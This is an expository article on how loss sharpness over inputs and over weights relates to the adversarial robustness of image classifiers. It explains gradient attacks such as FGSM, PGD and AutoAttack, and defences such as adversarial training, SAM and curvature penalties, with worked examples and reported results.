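# Loss sharpness and adversarial robustness: how flattening a model's loss in some directions can leave it sharper in others

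## Background: the loss as a surface over inputs and over weights

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Sharpness is a property of the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is on an example. The loss is sharp where a small change makes it rise quickly, and flat where the same change hardly moves it. Robustness and sharpness are related because the standard attacks search for a small input change that raises the loss a lot, and the standard defence trains the model until such changes are harder to find. Most of the work uses image classifiers, which are also the easiest case for stating the definitions.

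### One loss, two surfaces

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values, usually between 0 and 1) and returns a probability for each possible label. Its answer also depends on its weights $w$, the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the model gives to the right label $y$:

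$$L(w; x, y) = -\log p_y$$

A model's loss is about 0.1 when it gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

If we fix the weights and vary the image, the loss is a surface over inputs. If we fix the data and vary the weights, it is a surface over weights, normally averaged over many training examples. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, call these the input loss landscape and the weight loss landscape. Many papers write only "the loss landscape", which could mean either. Input sharpness is how fast the loss rises as the input changes, and weight sharpness is how fast it rises as the weights change.

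Training moves across the weight surface, while altering an image with the weights fixed moves across the input surface. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to improve the model, and the derivative with respect to the pixels shows how to alter an image so that the model gets it wrong.

### Slope and curvature

Take a loss with only two variables:

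$$L(a, b) = 5a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$$

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives, here $(10a,\ b)$, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. At the point $a = 0.1$, $b = 1$ it equals $(1, 1)$, so by slope alone the two directions are equally steep. But a step of 0.1 along $a$ raises the loss by 0.15, and the same step along $b$ raises it by 0.105. The difference comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records it:

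$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$, 10 and 1, are the curvatures in the principal directions. In this example those directions are the two axes, which is not true in general. A small step $\delta$ from any point with gradient $g$ changes the loss by roughly $g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$.

At the bottom of the bowl, where both variables are zero, the gradient is zero, so the curvature determines how the loss changes nearby. Researchers often summarize the Hessian by its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, which is 11 in this example. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) describes the trace as the classical measure of flatness over weights. However, the trace doesn't show how curvature is divided among directions. Reducing the curvature along $a$ from 10 to 1 would lower the trace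 from 11 to 2 without changing the curvature along $b$.

### Small changes, and how to measure "small"

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to raise the loss or change the predicted label. Researchers define "small" by choosing a norm to measure the change and a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, that sets its maximum size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, so under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker can change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

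Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, has 3,072 pixel values. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget, gives a perturbation of 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$, 1.7 in $\ell_2$ and 96 in $\ell_1$. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of 1 in all three norms, which is smaller than the first in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ but about 32 times larger in $\ell_\infty$. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies a norm and a budget. A larger budget $\epsilon$ makes attacks succeed more often but may also make the change visible, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes.

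In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a shift as small as 8/255 per pixel can matter. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $w \cdot x$, so adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker does best by moving every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ is fixed. For example, with 3,072 inputs, weights all of size 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by 4.8. If the perturbation's signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically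 move the score by less than 0.1.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it does have a gradient with respect to its input. Goodfellow and colleagues put that gradient in the place of the weights and called the result the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w; x, y)\big)$$

FGSM needs one gradient computation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a closely related version for an $\ell_2$ budget, which divides the gradient by its $\ell_2$ norm instead of taking signs. FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget for a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and it raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

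As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on images with random noise of size $\epsilon$ in each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. A network they trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%. This matters for flatness because teaching a model to ignore random directions did almost nothing to protect it in the direction an attacker would pick. They explained the attack's success on deep networks by the networks' linear behavior. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that explanation, because it found that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one, though the attack remains just as effective.

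Because the surface bends, one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w; x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$\Pi$ stands for projection. If a step leaves the budget, the attack moves the image back to the nearest point inside it, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point in the budget and often run the attack several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues conjectured in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker using only gradients will not find inputs with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

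Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they want, and it is the more natural measure when they want one particular output. Robust accuracy measured with such an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because the attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists.

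### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

That upper limit can be far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model puts almost all its probability on the right label, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a model's raw scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any predictions. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. When Croce and Hein divided that model's scores by a constant, plain PGD gave a much lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

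This is a case of gradient masking, where the model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the harmful perturbations that still exist. The input surface of such a model is flat at the data point, but the loss can be high a short distance away, so flatness at the point doesn't guarantee robustness around it.

AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of $2\epsilon$ and halve it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, is an existing attack that also uses the model's gradients but has a different design. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. A model counts as robust on an example only if all four attacks fail.

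Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers and, for all but two, measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It was probably adopted mainly because it has no settings to tune, so people who build a defence cannot weaken the test by accident. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed more than 120 defences with their accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

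### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the aim is to find

$$\min_w \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(w; x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: for this image and these weights, find the worst perturbation in the budget. The outer minimum is the defender's. In practice the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. If the inner maximum were small for every example, no perturbation in the budget could fool the model. PGD only approximates that maximum, though, so a low training loss is good evidence and falls short of a guarantee.

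Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, has the same shape. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, apply the perturbation to the weights and leave the images as they are:

$$\min_w \ \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L_S(w + v)$$

Here $L_S$ is the average loss on the training set and $\rho$ is the size of the neighbourhood around the current weights. The full objective also has a penalty on large weights. The inner maximum minus $L_S(w)$ measures weight sharpness, the most the loss can rise within distance $\rho$. SAM estimates the worst $v$ with a single uphill step, much as FGSM does for images, but it rescales the gradient to length $\rho$, whereas FGSM uses only the sign of each component. SAM then computes a second gradient at the uphill point and uses it to update the original weights, so each update requires two gradient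 computations.

Foret and colleagues designed SAM to improve accuracy on unseen data, not to defend against attacks, and it cut the test error of one CIFAR-10 network from 2.2% to 1.6%. The similarity between SAM's formula and that of adversarial training led Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, to run AutoAttack on networks trained with SAM alone. At a small $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% and accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations raised robust accuracy further, to 57.5%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 64.2%.

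### How a change to the input turns into a change to the weights

The likeness goes deeper than the notation, at least for a linear model. Take weights $w = (2, 1)$ and an input $x = (1, 2)$, which give a score of 4. Add $\delta = (0.1, 0.1)$ to the input and the score becomes 4.3. Now put the input back and change the weights to $(2.06, 1.12)$: the score is again 4.3. The general recipe for the weight change is

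$$v = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\|x\|^2}\, x, \qquad \text{so that} \quad (w + v) \cdot x = w \cdot (x + \delta)$$

Petzka and colleagues use a matrix version of this identity that holds exactly for a single layer of a network, with $x$ replaced by the features that enter the layer. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and every small change to the input is equivalent to a small change to the weights, then the model should also be robust to small input changes. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) start from a derivation of this kind in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, but they warn that it oversimplifies networks, whose non-linear layers distort a perturbation as it passes through them.

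Even in the linear case, the weight change $v$ depends on the input $x$. The same weight change leaves the score unchanged for a different input, $(2, -1)$, whereas adding $\delta$ to that input still shifts the score by 0.3. Wu and colleagues make the general point that an attacker picks a separate perturbation for every example, while a change to the weights acts on all examples together. A weight change that greatly increases the loss on just one image barely changes the average loss over 50,000 training images.

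The scale of the weights also complicates the comparison between the two surfaces. The length of $v$ grows with the size of the weights, so in a model with large weights a tiny input change can correspond to a weight change well outside the flat region. In a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature over the weights but leaves every output, and therefore the input surface, unchanged.

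### The claims at issue

Three claims run through this literature, and they need separate tests.

Adversarial training is based on the idea that flattening the loss near the data makes a model harder to attack. This idea concerns sharpness over inputs.

Flattening the loss in some directions can sharpen it farther from the data, under a different type of perturbation, or over the weights. Walter and colleagues argue that a model can stay robust beyond a small neighbourhood only if its loss curves sharply away from the data. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) states the claim about weights for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

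The last claim is that attacks succeed more often against sharper models. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) is the newest paper to make it, and compared image and language models trained by more efficient methods with conventionally trained ones. The efficiently trained models had sharper loss and were easier to attack. For the image classifiers, this held between pairs with nearly equal accuracy. Efficient training also changed the models' internal representations, so sharpness may not be what made them easier to attack.

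## The shape of the loss around a data point, and how training flattens it

The adversarial training objective contains only the loss on perturbed images, with no term for slope or curvature, so any flattening of the loss over inputs is a side effect that has to be measured. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured it in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

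### A few curved directions among thousands

The Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 eigenvalues, one for each input dimension. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues sorted them by size, averaged over 100 test images, and called the result the curvature profile. In a network with ordinary training, a few eigenvalues are large and the great majority are close to zero, so the loss around a typical image bends sharply in a few directions and is almost straight in the rest.

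The full matrix has more than nine million entries, so they worked from gradients instead. For a direction $z$ and a small step $h$,

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)}{h}$$

For the bowl $5a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$ from the background section, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at $a = 0.1$, $b = 1$, and $(2, 1)$ after a step of 0.1 along $a$. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives $(10, 0)$, which recovers the curvature of 10 along $a$. With real networks, $h$ shouldn't be too small. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its raw scores have zero curvature at almost every point, and only a step that crosses several pieces captures the changes in slope that matter to an attacker.

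This profile explains why random noise is mostly harmless. Suppose one direction has curvature 100, the other 3,071 have none, and the slope is zero. A step of length 0.14 along the curved direction raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.14^2 = 0.98$. In a random step of the same length, the curved direction accounts for on average only 1/3,072 of the squared length, so the loss rises by about 0.0003. Noise would have to be about 55 times longer to raise the loss as much. A nonzero slope wouldn't change this result much, because a random step is also nearly at right angles to the gradient.

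Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) give the same explanation in their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. They add that the curved directions are similar across images. This similarity helps explain universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images.

An attack can also fall between pure noise and a free choice of direction, with the attacker choosing any step within a random subspace. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives bounds for this case that depend on the subspace's dimension and on the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. If the loss is linear, the best step within a random 30-dimensional subspace has to be about 10 times as long as the best step overall to raise the loss by the same amount.

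Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Starting from the same network reduced other differences between the two. The large eigenvalues shrank strongly, and elaborate attacks lost most of their advantage over simple ones, because a single gradient already points close to the worst perturbation when the loss is nearly linear. Under perturbations of up to 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% against one-step FGSM and 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it was 61.0% and 56.9%.

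### How far an attacker has to go

In that experiment, curvature fell and robustness rose together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. The quadratic approximation gives a reason to expect it. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient, $v$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over inputs, and $c$ the loss gap, meaning how much the loss must rise before the label changes. (With two classes, the label changes when the loss passes $\log 2$, about 0.69.) Suppose for now that the gradient points along the most curved direction. A step of length $r$ that way raises the loss by $gr + \tfrac{1}{2}vr^2$, and the attack succeeds when the rise reaches $c$:

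$$\tfrac{1}{2} v r^2 + g r - c = 0$$

The positive solution is the length of the smallest harmful perturbation:

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2vc} - g}{v}$$

If $g = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, $r$ approaches $c/g = 2$ as $v$ goes to 0. At $v = 4$, $r$ is 0.59, and at $v = 100$ it is 0.14. So higher curvature can bring the nearest harmful image almost 15 times closer without changing the loss or slope at the original image. At $v = 100$, the slope contributes 0.07 of the rise in loss and the curvature 0.93.

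Shrinking the gradient is therefore a poor defence when curvature is high. If $g$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01 at $v = 100$, the distance $r$ grows only from 0.137 to 0.141. On a straight loss, the same change would increase $r$ from 2 to 100. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients may be only gradient masking.

In a real network the gradient doesn't line up exactly with the most curved direction, so their theorem gives two bounds on the $\ell_2$ length of the smallest harmful perturbation. The lower bound is the formula above, because $g$ and $v$ limit how much any step can gain from slope and curvature. The upper bound replaces $g$ with the component of the gradient along the most curved direction. The attacker can always move in that direction, so the smallest harmful perturbation cannot be longer than this bound.

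How far apart the bounds lie depends on the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the most curved direction. Averaged over 1,000 test images, it was 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, against about 0.02 for two random directions. For the example with $g = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the bounds are:

| Curvature $v$ | Lower bound | Upper bound, alignment 0.90 | Upper bound, alignment 0.43 |
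|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 4.65 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.139 |

The bounds are tight except when the loss is nearly straight. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, $c/g - 2vc^2/g^3$, but it is useful only when the curvature is very small. In this example, it drops below zero once $v$ exceeds 0.125.

All of this assumes that the quadratic approximation holds out to distance $r$ and that the networks being compared have the same slope and loss gap. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that, for classifiers in general, a curved decision boundary isn't necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on the boundary's distance from the data point. In neural networks, though, the curved and vulnerable directions seem to coincide.

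The result also seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, but the formula allows for both. A linear loss is still easy to attack if its slope is large, and for a given slope, upward curvature makes the attack easier.

### Penalising curvature directly

If adversarial training works by lowering curvature, then lowering curvature without any adversarial images should work too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a penalty called CURE (curvature regularization).

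Their starting point was the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$. A good estimate of that average takes many directions, and each one costs an extra backward pass through the network. Since only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient tends to point towards the most curved directions, CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the gradient rescaled to length 1:

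$$R(x) = \big\|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\big\|^2$$

Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of $R$. If the gradient is the same at both points, $R$ is zero no matter how steep the loss is. The step $hz$ goes in the same direction as an FGSM attack, but the penalty measures the change in gradient, not the loss at the end of the step. This difference matters because Mądry and colleagues had found that training on FGSM images didn't protect networks against stronger attacks.

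The CIFAR-10 results below come from applying CURE for 20 epochs to an already trained network. Robust accuracy is accuracy against 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. WideResNet is a larger network than ResNet-18.

| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
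| WideResNet, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE needs two backward passes per update, while training against a strong attack needs around ten. On SVHN, CURE reached 28.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 12/255, fairly close to the published 33% for adversarial training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked whether CURE was only hiding the gradients. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%. They also estimated the sum of squared eigenvalues from 100 random directions per image. This sum fell during training as robust accuracy rose, even though the penalty acts on only one direction per image.

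In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) later retested published models with an attack that targets each wrong label in turn. Accuracy under this attack was 37.6% for CURE and 44.5% for adversarial training, a wider gap than in the original CURE paper. (Their CURE model had 80.8% accuracy on unaltered images, so it may not be the network in the table.) When they trained their own models with both methods, the figures were 45.4% and 48.8%.

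In each of these comparisons, a penalty on curvature gives most, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because their second-order analysis misses part of what adversarial training does, or because they chose poor settings. They also conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness and is not a by-product. The experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a penalty on gradients can also change other things about a network.

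### Keeping the loss straight across the whole budget

CURE compares gradients at two points, while an attacker can use the whole budget. Qin and colleagues therefore measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within it:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big| L(x + \delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla L(x) \big|$$

By this definition, a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget changes the loss by at most $|\delta^\top \nabla L(x)| + \gamma$, the change predicted from the slope plus the largest error in that prediction.

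In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, which used adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, $\gamma$ was around 10 when the training attack took one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Adversarial training therefore flattens the loss over inputs only if the training attack is strong enough, and a weak attack can leave it highly curved.

Qin and colleagues' method, local linearity regularisation, finds the perturbation where the straight-line prediction of the loss is worst, and penalises both the prediction's error and the predicted change at that point. The search needs fewer optimisation steps than a strong training attack. On CIFAR-10, under the attack on every wrong label, a WideResNet trained this way reached 51.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training. Under a weaker attack, adversarial training scored higher, at 56.8% against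 54.2%, so testing with that attack alone would have ranked the methods wrongly. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the method reached 47% at a budget of 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training. The ImageNet test used only 1,000 images, and all these figures predate AutoAttack.

### A quadratic bound on the adversarial loss

More recent work tries to get the same flatness from cheap training, where the attack takes only one step per image. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the one-step attack and change the loss. They start from the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Cross-entropy is a simple convex function of the logits, however complicated the network is, and its curvature over them has a fixed limit. If the network gives class $i$ probability $p_i$, the absolute values in row $i$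 of the Hessian over the logits add up to $2p_i(1 - p_i)$. This is at most 1/2, so no eigenvalue can exceed 1/2 either. If $\Delta$ is the change in the logits that a perturbation $\delta$ causes, then

$$L(x + \delta) \le L(x) + \Delta^\top \nabla_f L + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|^2$$

where $\nabla_f L$ is the gradient over the logits at the unaltered image. For example, take two classes with logits 2 and 0, where the first class is right. The loss is 0.13. If a perturbation moves the logits to 0.5 and 1.5, the loss rises to 1.31, and the bound gives 1.61.

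You and Lee train on the right-hand side instead of the loss at the perturbed image. For small perturbations, the middle term is roughly the rise in loss predicted from the input gradient, so minimising it flattens the slope in the attack direction. The last term penalises any change in the logits, even one that doesn't raise the loss. Because the bound is pessimistic, training on it can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. A second version therefore shifts gradually from the bound back to the usual adversarial loss during training.

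The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255, with the bound applied throughout training. PGD training takes ten attack steps and the other methods take one. N-FGSM adds strong noise before its step, FGSM-CKPT varies the length of its step, and FGSM-RS starts from a random point. ELLE-A, from 2024, builds on local linearity regularisation but takes less compute.

| Training method | Unaltered images, alone | Unaltered images, with bound | AutoAttack, alone | AutoAttack, with bound |
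|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 81.5% | 80.2% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 80.8% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.0% | 87.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| ELLE-A | 82.1% | 77.6% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% | 71.1% | 43.3% | 38.5% |

Most of these gains are modest, and the bound made almost no difference under AutoAttack with two other one-step methods. TRADES, a ten-step method from 2019 that trains the network to give similar outputs on original and perturbed images, reached 50.2% without the bound, which is higher than any result in the table. The bound's advantage is shorter training time, since N-FGSM with the bound trained in 0.70 hours, compared with 3.50 for TRADES.

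The bound made FGSM-RS worse because, according to You and Lee, this method often produces poor perturbations, so the bound smooths the loss around points that no real attacker would use. The benefit shrinks as the budget grows, because the bound gets looser. For PGD training, it fell from 2.1 percentage points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255.

You and Lee computed the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for 1,000 test images to check that the loss over inputs had become flatter. The average was generally smaller for networks trained with the bound. This agrees with the CURE results, but the bound also limits how far the logits move, which could improve robustness even without lower curvature.

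### Smoothing for sparse attacks

The results so far are for attacks that change every pixel a little. A sparse attack can change a few pixels by any amount, with an $\ell_0$ limit on how many. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that one-step training fails against sparse attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 20 pixels, it gave 0.0% robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of strong sparse attacks, while training with 20 steps gave 36.2%.

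The network had learned to handle only the attack used in its training. It correctly classified 90.4% of images after one-step perturbations, but only 77.5% of unaltered images. Zhong and colleagues then shrank the perturbations in stages to test whether the one-step attack was overshooting. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the attack was changing the wrong pixels rather than changing them too much. Existing remedies that adjust the step size didn't fix this.

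The "loss smoothing" in their title refers to the loss surface over weights. A tiny change to the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different set of pixels, which abruptly changes the gradient used in training. Their bound on this change in the gradient grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations, which can be much larger for sparse attacks than for the other kinds. They also found that the ten largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian of the adversarial loss were larger for a sparse budget of a single pixel than for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks at their usual budgets.

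Zhong and colleagues smooth this surface in two ways. Soft labels spread some of the target probability over the wrong classes, which limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. A trade-off loss mixes the loss on the original image with the adversarial loss:

$$(1 - \lambda)\, L(x) + \lambda \max_{\delta} L(x + \delta)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ makes the jumps in the gradient smaller, but the network also trains less on attacks. The trade-off loss alone raised robust accuracy only from 0.0% to 2.6%. Soft labels made from the network's own past predictions raised it to 29.3%. A one-step version of TRADES, which already uses both ideas, reached 31.0% alone, 61.4% with the additional soft labels, and 63.0% with random noise also added to the training images. The same combination with 20-step attacks reached 65.5% but took 5 hours 22 minutes to train, compared with 50 minutes for the one-step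 version.

Soft labels evidently helped more than the trade-off loss. They also reduce ordinary overfitting, so smoothness may not explain all of the benefit. Because Zhong and colleagues measured smoothness over the weights, their results don't show whether the loss over inputs became flatter.

### Straighter components don't always help

A network can be most robust when its activation functions bend moderately, although straighter ones might be expected to give a flatter loss and more robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the maximum second derivative of a family of smooth activations and gave each network full adversarial training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when that maximum was between 4 and 10. This held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for three training methods, and on CIFAR-10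 for two network sizes.

Yu and colleagues argue that straighter activations limit what the network can represent, while more sharply bent ones make the loss sharper over the weights. Their measure of weight curvature, based on the diagonal of the Hessian, was lowest when the activation's maximum second derivative was in the same range of 4 to 10, so the straightest activations did not give the flattest loss over the weights. Yu and colleagues trained each combination only once and did not study curvature over inputs. Still, the range is far above some earlier choices, such as the softplus activation that Qin and colleagues used, which has a maximum second derivative of 0.25.

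### What a loss plot can and cannot show

Papers on robustness often include a three-dimensional picture of the loss around one image. To make one, researchers choose two directions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and compute

$$L(x + \alpha u_1 + \beta u_2)$$

for a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The height of the surface is the loss. One direction usually comes from an attack and the other is random. You and Lee used the input gradient and a random direction, with 50 steps along each from zero to the attack budget. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, used a 20-step PGD perturbation and a direction that moves each pixel value up or down at random. They judged their network's surface to be "visibly flatter" than the baseline's.

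The random direction $u_2$ adds very little to the plot. If $u_2$ has length 1, the curvature along it is $u_2^\top H u_2$, and its average over all random directions is the trace of the Hessian $H$ divided by the number of dimensions. If 30 of the 3,072 directions have curvature 100 and the rest have none, the average is 3,000/3,072, or about 1. The plot will then look almost flat along $u_2$, even though an attacker has 30 sharply curved directions to choose from.

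A plot of the loss along the attack direction shows only what that attack found. If gradient masking kept the attack from finding the harmful direction, the plot can make a fragile network look flat. The plot is also somewhat circular if the training method penalises the loss along the gradient and the plot then uses the gradient as its axis. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show cross-sections of one network around one image that range from highly curved to flat, depending on the two directions chosen. A flat plot is therefore weak evidence that the loss is flat everywhere else, though a sharp peak is good evidence that it is sharp somewhere.

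You and Lee acknowledge that their plot covers a single image and gives a limited view, so they also computed eigenvalues for 1,000 images. The largest eigenvalue accounts for every direction, but it describes the loss only very close to each image. A strong attack such as AutoAttack searches the whole perturbation budget, so a flatness plot is much more convincing alongside an AutoAttack result.

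Plots over weights have the same weakness, with millions of directions instead of thousands. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a study of vision-language models, includes such plots but describes them as qualitative and "used only for illustration". Its measurements use the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian and an estimate that combines all the eigenvalues.

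## The argument that flattening the loss in one place steepens it in another

A classifier has to give different answers for an image of a cat and an image of a dog, so its output has to change somewhere between the two. If training makes the output change less near each image, it must change faster in between. The argument that flattening a loss moves the steepness elsewhere rests mainly on this point. It also holds that the norm of an attack determines which directions count as steep, and that a model with too few parameters may be unable to keep its steep regions away from the data. These points are all sound, but only under narrower conditions than the full argument needs.

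### Along a path, the slopes add up

Follow the loss for the label "cat" along a straight line of length 1 from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog. Suppose the model gives that label a probability of 0.9 at the cat and 0.01 at the dog, so that the loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6. If $L(t)$ is the loss at distance $t$, then

$$\int_0^1 L'(t)\, dt = L(1) - L(0) = 4.5$$

The total depends only on the two ends, so the average slope is 4.5 whatever happens in between. If training flattens the first 0.4 of the line completely, the other 0.6 must have an average slope of 7.5. If it also flattens the last 0.4, around the dog, the middle 0.2 must have an average slope of 22.5.

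Flattening also creates curvature. The loss that rises evenly has a slope of 4.5 everywhere and no curvature. The flattened version has to bend upwards where the steep stretch begins and downwards where it ends. If the slope climbs from 0 to 22.5 within a distance of 0.05, the curvature there averages 450.

The equation also holds for curved paths, but a longer path requires a gentler average slope, so the closest pairs of images with different labels require the steepest slopes. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that if two training points of different classes are very close, a classifier that gets both right must be steep near them. It also describes an extreme case of flattening, with one training point at 0, the other at 1, and a classifier that switches its answer abruptly at 0.5. The output is perfectly flat around both points and infinitely steep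 at the boundary, so an attacker who can move the input by 0.51 always succeeds, while a limit of 0.49 prevents any attack from working.

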